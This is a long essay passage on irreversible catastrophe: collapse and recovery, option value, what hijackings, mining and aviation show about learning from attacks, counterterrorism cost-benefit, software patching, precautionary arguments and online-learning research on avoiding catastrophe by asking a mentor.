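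Her main reason is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people remain, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each, it is 45 per cent, because there are fewer groups that might survive. The supplies left in shops and warehouses would also give people time to learn to farm.

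This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Droughts and feuds strike one group at a time, but a global winter would hit all of them together, and so might a disease that travelers or animals carried from group to group. Rodriguez acknowledges that the more the groups' fates are linked, the more her calculation understates the danger.

To recover, survivors would also have to rebuild. In a second essay, Rodriguez expected that a world reduced to hunting and gathering would return to farming, because people invented it independently in several places after the last ice age. The return of industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. Her best guess was that, if history ran again, the right conditions would take about 10,000 years to arise. Assuming that surviving books, tools and skills would make the process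 3 to 90 times faster, she estimated that it would take 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Rodriguez put the odds of regaining technological civilization at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. She derived these figures by asking whether a natural disaster would wipe people out before they finished rebuilding, and took that chance to be about 1 in 870,000 each year. The figures are less reassuring than they look because they leave out anything people might do to one another, as well as the possibility that people survive indefinitely but never industrialize. Rodriguez published her essay as an outdated draft and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

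Recovery may also depend on fuel. Britain industrialized with easily accessible coal, and much of the world's accessible coal is now gone. A Happier World expects humanity to recover even if 99 per cent of people died, but warns that the remaining 80 million would find it incredibly hard to industrialize without such coal.

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on what follows a catastrophe, objects that the literature rarely looks past the probability of "recovery". It proposes measuring a catastrophe by how much it lowers the chance that humanity eventually flourishes. If a collapse lowered that chance from 50 to 40 per cent, it would be a fifth as bad as extinction, even if industry fully recovered. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery, raises a related concern in a comment on the video from A Happier World. He considers both extinction after a collapse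 and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though possible. He is more concerned that the political and ethical systems dominating a recovered world could be much worse than today's.

A collapse can fall short of existential catastrophe and still leave nobody able to correct what failed. The optimists have the stronger argument about extinction, since eight billion people in every climate on Earth would be very hard to kill off. But their argument gives little support to governing by trial and error. If hunters' descendants reinvent the steam engine after 3,000 years, humanity will have recovered, yet the society that made the original mistake will be gone, and its successors may not know what the mistake was.

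### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a more exact way to think about irreversible damage. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about whether to develop natural areas, and Claude Henry wrote about investment in general. They separately reached much the same result. If a decision is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to learn more later, waiting is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests.

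Suppose a government must decide whether to clear a forest for farmland. If it clears the forest now, the land yields 10 in the first of two periods and 60 in the second, for a total of 70. If it keeps the forest, it gets nothing in the first period. In the second, the forest turns out to be worth either nothing or 100, perhaps because it protects a city's water supply. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the forest is worth 50 on average. Since 70 is more than 50, clearing it looks like the better choice.

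But a government that waits can still clear the forest later. Suppose it learns the forest's true value before the second period starts. It keeps the trees and gets 100 if that value is 100, and clears them and gets 60 if the value is zero. The average is 80, which is more than 70, so it should wait.

The gain comes entirely from learning. Without new information, the government would do best to clear the forest in the second period and get 60, and it would have been better off clearing it at once. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 60 to 80, so the option is worth 20, and the government should give up at most 20 in first-period income to keep it. If clearing the forest at once brought in 25 in the first period instead of 10, the total would be 85, and the government should clear it.

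Irreversibility matters just as much as learning. If the government could restore the forest at no cost, it would have no reason to wait. It would clear the forest now, collect the 10, and restore it later if it proved valuable, for an average of 90.

In the example, the information arrives whether or not anyone cuts down a tree, but often people can get information only by acting. An engineer may be able to find out how a new reactor fails only by running one, in which case nothing is learned by waiting. A small trial may then be the best choice, if its worst outcome is bearable. The reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry therefore supports caution much more strongly where study can reveal the danger in advance than where only experience can.

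Delaying action to study a risk can itself allow irreversible harm, as when a species goes extinct while biologists are still surveying it. *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (Wiener, 2017) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the point that a risk of irreversible harm may justify acting before studying.

### Hard cases

A society can recover from many irreversible losses. A fire at Brazil's National Museum in 2018 destroyed irreplaceable recordings of indigenous languages that nobody speaks any more, but Brazil survived, and it can fit its other museums with sprinklers. Every murder is irreversible too. If permanence alone justified doing whatever it took to stop a harm, governments would have to treat almost every crime that way. Option value gives permanent losses extra weight, but the forest example shows that the extra weight can be modest.

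A repeated loss is harder to classify. Suppose attackers destroy one city of a million people somewhere in the world every year. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so it would keep growing. If each city took ten years to rebuild, about ten would lie in ruins at any time. The world could withstand that, despite terrible losses. A single country with ten large cities could not withstand it if all the attacks fell there, because its first city would barely be rebuilt when the tenth was destroyed.

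A harm is recoverable when a society can correct what failed as well as rebuild. The sign of this is that similar losses become rarer. A world that lost thirty cities to attacks in thirty years would not be correcting what failed, even if it rebuilt quickly enough for each attack to seem recoverable on its own.

Slow damage may never produce a disaster to recover from. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on existential risk focuses too much on single events that could kill everyone. They treat risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. For an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the vulnerability is the weakness of the buildings, and the exposure is the number of people living near the fault. If buildings decay until they are twice as likely to fall, the risk doubles even though the fault has not changed. They think a civilization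 could likewise become so weak that an ordinary shock would destroy it.

Manheim suggests in *Systemic Existential Risk* that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility may be inevitable. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks from artificial intelligence. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, while an accumulative risk consists of smaller harms that weaken economies and political institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

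A country could lose its ability to recover from harm so gradually that no one notices. Suppose attacks and neglect put 5 per cent of its working hospitals, courts and power stations out of use every year, and it repairs enough to keep the net loss to 1 per cent. No single year looks like a disaster, but after 69 years half of them are gone. At some point the country can no longer repair what it loses.

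The weakness of such accounts is that they can include almost any social problem. Liu and colleagues suggest, for example, that automated propaganda and unemployment could breed distrust, which could ruin international cooperation and leave the world unable to deal with climate change or engineered diseases. Each step is plausible, but people could interrupt the chain at many points. To show that slow damage is unrecoverable, one would have to identify what is wearing out and explain why nobody will repair it in time.

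A lasting tyranny, which some fear security measures themselves could produce, would be unrecoverable if the regime could permanently suppress every critic and block every reform, because nobody could correct the error that brought it to power. This could happen even if the regime killed few people, the population grew and the factories ran well, leaving no sign of harm in the usual statistics. If the regime ruled the whole world, this would be an existential catastrophe, even with nearly everyone still alive.

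Whether a tyranny is a recoverable harm depends on how long it lasts, which people at the time cannot know. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, and most people who lived under Stalin died before it fell. Throughout that time, Soviet rulers faced pressure from other countries and from rivals within the party. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so the fall of past tyrannies is only weak evidence that a global one would also end.

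## How defenders learn from attacks that they survive

A society that survives an attack becomes safer only if somebody notices the attack, explains how it succeeded, finds a fix and gets that fix to everyone who faces the same danger. By then the attackers may have changed their methods. Airlines and governments have gone through this cycle several times with hijackers.

### Fifty years of hijackings

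In 1972, American air passengers could walk from the curb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and very few went through a metal detector. The journalist Brendan Koerner writes in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States during a five-year wave that was then ending. Hijackings were quick to notice and explain, because the hijacker announced it and had usually just carried a weapon aboard. Finding a fix that airlines would accept took longer, because many early hijackers only wanted to reach Cuba and airlines preferred flying them there to searching every customer.

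The first fix for hijackings was a light one. A psychologist named Dailey drew up a checklist of suspicious behavior, such as paying for a ticket in an unusual way or avoiding eye contact. He tuned it to pick out no more than three travelers in a thousand, whom staff could then check with handheld metal detectors (Koerner, *The Skies Belong to Us*, 2013). Hijackings continued, and in November 1972 three men seized a Southern Airways plane and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Screening of all passengers began on 5 January 1973.

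American hijackings fell quickly after the change. The economist William Landes counted more than 20 a year before it, with a peak of 38 in 1969, and one or two a year afterwards, according to *Crowdsourcing air hijacking prevention in 1968*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It! Some attackers turned to other targets. *Can crime be deterred*, on the same blog, describes a surge in embassy takeovers after the crackdown. Once governments had fortified their embassies, it says, more diplomats were kidnapped and murdered outside them.

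By 2001, American airports had good defenses against hijackings like those of 1972. The 9/11 Commission found that metal detectors were set to react to at least as much metal as in a small handgun. The Federal Aviation Administration's strategy was to negotiate with hijackers, and no American plane had been hijacked for 15 years, according to AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*. Waiting and bargaining had usually saved lives when hijackers wanted money or a flight to Havana, but it was disastrous against men who wanted to crash the plane. Officials had thought about suicide hijackings as early as 1998 but considered them unlikely and concentrated on explosives, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*. A presidential commission on aviation security had not discussed them in its 1997 report.

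On September 11, 2001, airline passengers learned within hours to resist hijackers. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 in the morning. People aboard United Airlines Flight 93 heard about the attacks by telephone, and at 9:57 they fought back. The hijackers crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field, well short of Washington. Airlines later fitted cockpit doors that intruders could not break down, but these doors could also keep out a pilot. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

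The total harm a society suffers while learning to stop a kind of attack is roughly the number of attacks that succeed before a fix is in place, multiplied by the damage each one does. Nobody died in most of the 130 hijackings. If each had killed as many people as the two planes that struck New York in 2001 did on average, about 179,000 people would have died. The United States would still have survived, but it would surely have started searching passengers much sooner.

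### The argument for trial and error

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal" engineers, who make small changes and compare the results with what they expected, over utopian planners, who redesign a society as a whole. A planner who changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused the harm. "He knows that we can learn only from our mistakes," Popper writes of the piecemeal engineer, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*. Popper also wanted citizens to question their institutions as scientists question theories, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. A government that punishes people for reporting failures will tend to repeat those failures.

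The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to dangerous technology. In a letter dated 1 April 1979 (*Trial Without Error*, 1979), four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he denied that the accident had refuted his view that taking no risks is the biggest risk of all. He developed the argument at length in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation, or trying to prevent harm before it occurs, with resilience, or learning from harm how to bounce back in better shape.

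His first reason for favoring resilience is that anticipation requires so much knowledge. As he and his son explain in *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky), a government that tries to anticipate harm has to know what kind is coming, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience depends instead on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and communications, which people can apply to problems nobody foresaw. A bomb detector is useful only against bombs, whereas a hospital with spare beds and trained staff can help after a bombing, a train crash or an epidemic.

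He also argued that the same thing often brings both safety and harm. If the American government had permanently banned polio vaccines after the Cutter accident of 1955, it would have prevented some vaccine injuries but left millions of children exposed to polio. Expensive precautions can also do harm by making people poorer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

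A third argument, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, is that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Competing companies can try different designs, and the survivors can copy what worked. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, stresses Wildavsky's own condition for this argument, that backups help only if they do not all fail together.

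Wildavsky did allow exceptions. He preferred anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it, as when engineers know that a dam's spillway is too small for the river's floods. When either kind of knowledge was missing, he leaned toward resilience, because preventive measures might do more harm than good. He also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

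His test for using anticipation depends on how well people understand a danger, not on how much damage it could do. Under this test, societies would rely on resilience against a poorly understood new weapon, even if it could kill most of humanity and the survivors might not recover. His argument is much more convincing for industrial chemicals, where regulators can overestimate a small risk and ban something useful.

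Short also thinks Wildavsky relies too heavily on experience and too little on basic science, which can reveal a danger before anyone suffers from it. He points out, too, that an average gain for society may be little comfort to the people who suffer from others' errors. *Variability*, a paper on industrial safety by Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), makes the related point that being able to rebuild a collapsed highway bridge makes a society resilient to bridge collapses, but is no reason to call a bridge with a significant chance of collapsing safe enough.

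### Four conditions for learning

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, agree that people generally need trial and error to make good decisions about complex problems. But they name four features of environmental dangers that hinder this, and each implies a condition for learning from attacks.

For trial and error to work, each failure has to leave enough people and institutions unharmed to investigate it and carry on. A hijacking endangered one planeload of people and, until 2001, seldom anyone on the ground. Some trials expose very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone on Earth, at once.

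Errors can also have irreversible effects. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of polluted groundwater that takes centuries to become clean. A society can still learn from a permanent loss, as Brazil could from its museum fire, as long as it can still use the lesson.

The third obstacle is delay. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. Attackers can also cause delays deliberately. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds, and nobody discovered it for about nine months. Delay matters most when the harm grows by itself. If the number of people with a disease doubles every week, it will be about a thousand times larger after ten weeks without detection.

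Finally, somebody has to be able to monitor the hazards and tell which warnings matter, and there may be too many hazards for that. More than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use in the United States when Morone and Woodhouse wrote, and regulators lacked the information even to rank them by importance.

Despite these obstacles, Morone and Woodhouse found that risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They partly credit deliberate strategies, such as limiting damage in advance and testing for harm early, but they acknowledge that the country might have been lucky, or that some harm, such as cancers from chemicals already in use, might not have shown up yet.

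### Do organizations learn from disasters?

Coal mining provides some of the most detailed evidence. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) used federal records of accidents, 938 of them fatal, at 20,864 American mines from 1983 to 2006. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85 per cent over the next two years, according to a summary from Madsen's university, BYU. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 per cent for a year.

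Other mines learned much less. A fatal accident anywhere in the country lowered the chance of one at any other mine by 2.5 to 3 per cent, which is a small effect for each mine but applied to thousands of them.

Madsen could not tell from the data why the lessons faded, but points to staff turnover, which was 37 per cent a year in the industry. If every worker is equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those employed at the time of an accident remain after five years. Memory matters because an average mine has a fatal accident only once every 250 years, by Madsen's estimate.

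This rarity also makes the 85 per cent figure less certain than it looks. At the average rate, 938 mines would have seven or eight fatal accidents in two years, and an 85 per cent reduction would leave about one. Large mines have more accidents, so the true numbers are probably higher, but the estimate still depends on a small number of repeated disasters.

Rocket launches fail much more often. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, they still had 89 per cent of the knowledge they gained from a failure a year later, but only 34 per cent of the knowledge they gained from a success. If knowledge kept fading at the same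 rate, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years.

A statistical problem casts doubt on the launch result. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested the usual method, which predicts each outcome from an organization's running totals of past successes and failures. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 per cent chance of failure, so that no learning could take place. The method still showed strong evidence of learning from failure. When they repeated the simulation, about half the runs gave statistically significant results, although only 5 per cent should have.

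The false result comes from the way the totals grow. In the run of attempts up to the first failure, the failure comes last, when the total of past successes is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The same thing happens between each failure and the next. But the failure rate does not actually rise over time, so the method offsets this false effect with an opposite one, in which past failures seem to make new failures less likely.

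Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used this method, though they did not reanalyze its data. Their own method looks at the few attempts that follow each outcome. When they applied it to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. In some versions, a failed operation even made another failure more likely. The committee that gave the paper the 2026 *Strategy Science* best-paper award judged that case studies and interviews are more informative here than large statistical samples, unless researchers correct the method (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

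Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually answered between 2 and 5 per cent. When she asked what share people treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 per cent. Such widespread blame gives employees good reason to hide mistakes that others could learn from.

Commercial aviation has the best long-run record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would be killed in an accident or an attack. The table gives their results, as MIT News reported them in *Study*.

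| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer for passengers in half a century. Accident investigations surely contributed, but Barnett also credits better technology, training and regulation, and his figures do not show how much each contributed. They also leave out people on the ground, who made up most of the dead on 11 September 2001.

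Lessons from crashes do not reach everyone. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the weakest safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that governments had completed 63 per cent of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The share was 81 per cent in Russia and neighboring states but 19 per cent in Africa. Without a report, an airline on another continent may never hear about the fault that caused a crash.

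IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, and 241 of them were on a single Air India flight. But the fatal accident rate fell over the longer term, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

### How much safety is worth buying

If the worst possible loss has a known limit, a government can ask whether a safety measure is worth its price. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, did this for American counterterrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They estimated the extra spending on homeland security since 2001 at about $75 billion a year, and asked how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to pay for itself.

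The break-even number of attacks per year is the yearly cost of the extra security spending divided by the product of the loss from one attack and the share of the risk that the spending removes. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the spending removed 45 per cent of the risk. For an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, with a loss of about $100 million, the spending would break even at 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. Nothing suggests that terrorists would otherwise have carried out nearly that many, so the spending looks excessive.

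Defenders can use the same reasoning to compare individual measures. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. American regulators commonly accept several million dollars per life saved, which is well above the estimate for the doors but far below the one for the marshals.

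One objection is that the large result depends on a cap on the damage. The table applies the same formula to bigger losses.

| Loss from one attack | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $200 billion, roughly the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 | One every 14 months |
| $5 trillion | One every 30 years |
| $110 trillion, about a year of world output | One every 660 years |

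Defenders can tell from experience that terrorists do not set off four car bombs a day in American cities, but not whether the chance of a $110 trillion attack is one in 660 a year or one in 66,000. The case for the spending depends on that chance. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller argues that a terrorist group has a vanishingly small chance of getting a nuclear bomb because it would have to overcome so many obstacles. That may be right, but his argument rests on how bombs are built and guarded, not on a count of past attacks.

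### When the attacker learns too

Unlike methane in a coal mine, hijackers respond to defenses and to one another. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003, with especially complete data on 828 from before 1986. They found that a cluster of successful hijackings led to more attempts, while a cluster of failures did not. Other attackers, as well as defenders, therefore learn from a successful attack.

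They also found that hijacking attempts became less frequent after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints. But when they analyzed terrorists separately from other hijackers, such as people seeking ransom or passage to Cuba, they found that the measures they tested had significantly reduced only the hijackings by non-terrorists. The fall in the total after 1973 is therefore weak evidence of how well screening deterred the most determined attackers.

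Counting only the attacks that a measure was meant to stop can exaggerate its benefit. If metal detectors prevent ten hijackings but lead to four embassy sieges, the gain is smaller than the fall in hijackings alone implies. It could even be a loss if the new method has a much higher damage ceiling than the old one. Attackers also have trouble learning, because those in prison have little chance to improve their methods. Landes's figures, as reported, show that police caught every American hijacker between 1973 and 1976.

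Publishing findings is also riskier when the harm was deliberate. Airlines benefit when investigators publish everything about an accidental crash, because describing a mechanical failure doesn't make another one more likely. An equally full account of how someone smuggled a bomb through an airport would help the next bomber.

Customers cannot protect themselves from a security flaw in a program until the software company issues a patch, which is an update that closes the flaw. But attackers can compare the old program with the new one, see what has changed and work out how to break into any computer that still runs the old version. Customers therefore need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw on their computers.

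In March 2017, Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had been secretly exploiting. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. On 12 May, malicious software called WannaCry used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to turn patients away. The fix had been available for two months, but many organizations had not installed it.

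NotPetya, the software that crippled Maersk and Merck, appeared six weeks after WannaCry and used the same flaw. By then many more organizations had installed the patch. But NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to log in to others on the network, so one unpatched machine could endanger hundreds of patched ones.

Patching meets some of the conditions for learning well. A company can often use a backup to repair the damage, and it can send the same fix to millions of customers in a day. The number of flaws is a bigger problem. Most organizations cannot install every patch at once without interrupting their work, so they have to guess which flaws attackers will use first. Searching for flaws faster makes software safer only if its maintainers can write the fixes and its users install them.

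Some users do not know they have the faulty software. In December 2021, the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a free component that records events inside other programs, announced a flaw that let attackers take control of a computer by getting Log4j to record a short line of text. Attackers began searching for vulnerable machines almost immediately. The first patch was incomplete, and the volunteers had to issue several more. Log4j was built into thousands of other products, and many of their owners had never heard of it. An American government review board estimated in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

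## The argument that unrecoverable harm must be prevented

A country can live with a software flaw for ten years because the victims of each break-in are still there to repair the damage. Some attacks might leave nobody to repair anything. The argument for stopping those attacks in advance has five steps:

1. Some attacks could do unrecoverable harm.
2. Learning from an error requires surviving it.
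3. No other source of knowledge is good enough in time.
4. So defenders must stop the first attack.
5. Only preventive control can stop it.

If all five steps are true, societies need preventive control against such attacks, however they deal with lesser ones. Step 4 is meant to follow from the first three steps and the assumption that a society should not accept unrecoverable harm. Step 5 is a separate claim about which defenses work and does not follow from the earlier steps.

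### Four versions

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave the oldest of these versions in the 1970s. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that modern technology had given people powers for which traditional ethics had no precedent. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". Jonas also wanted people to put well-grounded fears of disaster ahead of equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, reads this as advice about what to do, not what to believe. Homeowners similarly insure houses that they don't expect to burn.

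Learning is central to the version of the argument that Bostrom published in 2002, but it plays little part in Jonas's rule, which is a moral prohibition. Bostrom notes that humanity has repeatedly faced and survived wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and world wars, so trial and error could shape people's habits and institutions. He calls this approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" unworkable for existential risks. Dealing with those risks takes foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to act decisively and accept the economic and moral sacrifices he expects this to involve.

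The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that the best case for acting early against rare catastrophes is the inability to learn from experience. He distinguishes this reason from uncertainty, with which people often confuse it. Defenders of precaution usually appeal to uncertainty when they argue that regulators should not wait for proof of harm. Either reason can apply without the other. The effects of a new food additive may be very uncertain, but regulators can withdraw it if people fall ill. Astronomers can estimate fairly well how often huge asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody could learn from such an impact.

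Wiener also explains why governments tend to neglect such dangers. Politicians usually act after a crisis, and a catastrophe that can happen only once leaves no earlier crisis to react to. In Wiener (2010), *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a set of slides for an OECD conference, he suggests that the public usually worries more than experts do about unusual but vivid dangers, such as terrorism, while experts worry more about extremely rare catastrophes.

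The fourth version comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, in which "ruin" means a loss that ends the game. A gambler who has lost his last dollar cannot place another bet to win it back. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply this idea to whole societies. If an action might cause severe global harm, they would forbid it until its supporters show with near-certainty that it is safe. They want this rule only for ruin that could spread through the whole system. For local harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the kind of small, tested changes that Popper favored.

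Bostrom is more wary of such rules. He agrees that people have to act on the risk as they currently understand it, but warns that fixed rules about who bears the burden of proof can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

Much also depends on how people classify a danger. Taleb and colleagues consider nuclear power, at least in small amounts, a local and well-studied risk that governments can handle by weighing costs and benefits. Jonas, by Rendall's account, had a very similar rule but counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. Taleb and colleagues would apply their own rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants. Their case against the crops has a weak point, since a gene can spread everywhere without doing harm. One of their examples is the nineteenth-century potato famine, which resulted from relying on one crop, had nothing to do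 with genetic engineering and was far from global.

### How small the risk has to be

If the chance of ruin is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century, a society has to keep the yearly risk to about 1 in 10,000.

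| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These figures imply a very high standard for the police. The government in the earlier example faced twenty pathogen plots in ten years. With a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, it had only a 36 per cent chance of stopping all twenty. Over a century it would face 200 plots, and for a 99 per cent chance of stopping every one, it would have to miss no more than about one plot in 20,000 on average. Nobody could confirm from experience that a police force was this good, because at two plots a year it would take 10,000 years to face 20,000.

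Taleb and colleagues point out that any fixed yearly risk of ruin, however small, eventually leads to ruin. They conclude that people should treat every genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That goes too far, because the risk may not stay fixed. Suppose it is 1 per cent a year for the first decade and then halves every decade. The chance of surviving the first century is then about 82 per cent, and the chance of surviving forever is almost the same. A society has a chance of lasting forever if its yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, which requires it to keep getting safer without ever suffering the disaster.

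The table also assumes that people know the risk. Suppose instead that the annual risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of surviving a century rises from 37 to 57 per cent, because the risk may be zero.

### Learning when one mistake is final

Computer scientists study the same problem formally in online learning, where a program faces a long series of situations, chooses an action in each, and tries to improve. Its regret is the gap between how well it does and how well some reference, such as an expert, would have done. The usual guarantee is that the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero. A program that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which is excellent for recommending films but worthless if one of those mistakes is fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe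 in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most such programs in effect try every possible behavior, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two possible actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The learner can only guess, and what it learns afterwards is useless. More generally, an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner takes a grave risk whether it tries the action or ignores it.

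Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some periodically reset the learner to its starting point. Others score it only on how well it handles the situations it reaches. By that standard, a learner that ends up in Hell gets a perfect score from then on, because all actions there are equally bad. A government that had wrecked its country would also score perfectly if it then managed what was left as well as anyone could.

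Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead treat the payoff of each decision as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of survival, as in the table of yearly risks, so a hundred decisions at 99 per cent each give 37 per cent. The goal is stricter than usual because the total extra chance of catastrophe must shrink toward zero, not just the average per decision. The learner never sees how risky a decision was, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It can, however, ask a mentor, who demonstrates what he would do in the current situation.

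The learner can also transfer lessons between similar cases, an assumption that the papers call local generalization. If a doctor explains how to treat a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray, the same treatment is probably right for an otherwise similar 3.1-millimeter spot.

Even with this help, a learner that asks about only a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some situations, although the mentor never would. The proof of this result relies on many small dangers.

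Suppose a learner has to make a million decisions, each between two actions, and the situations fall evenly into 10,000 groups. In each group, one action is safe and the other has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner can't infer anything about one group from the mentor's answer about another. If it asks 1,000 questions, it can know the safe action in at most 1,000 groups. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about half. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong decisions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. Yet its average risk per decision is only about 1 in 89,000, which looks excellent by the usual standard.

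The result changes if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. For example, a doctor might operate on every spot above a certain size. Each of his answers narrows down the cutoff, which helps predict his answers in many other cases. For such rules, the 2024 paper describes a program that decides familiar cases itself and asks the mentor when a case is too unlike those it has already asked about. Learning the rule keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar cases keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of decisions grows, the program's total risk approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions it asks about falls toward zero. If an opponent picks the cases to confuse the program, the proof requires a stricter definition of a simple rule.

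The 2025 paper extends this to learners whose actions permanently change their situation and who must do well, not merely survive. Plaut and colleagues think it may contain the first proof that a learner can succeed in an unknown and dangerous environment without starting over.

But becoming self-sufficient can take a very long time. The bound on the number of questions grows with the number of decisions T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten, which is more than half of the decisions.

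### Who could be the mentor for a society?

Unlike a surgical robot, which can ask a surgeon, a society facing a new weapon has nobody obvious to ask. If the harm is local, it can learn from other countries, as when a government that has never dealt with a certain disease copies one that has. It can't do this if the harm is worldwide, because there is no other civilization to learn from.

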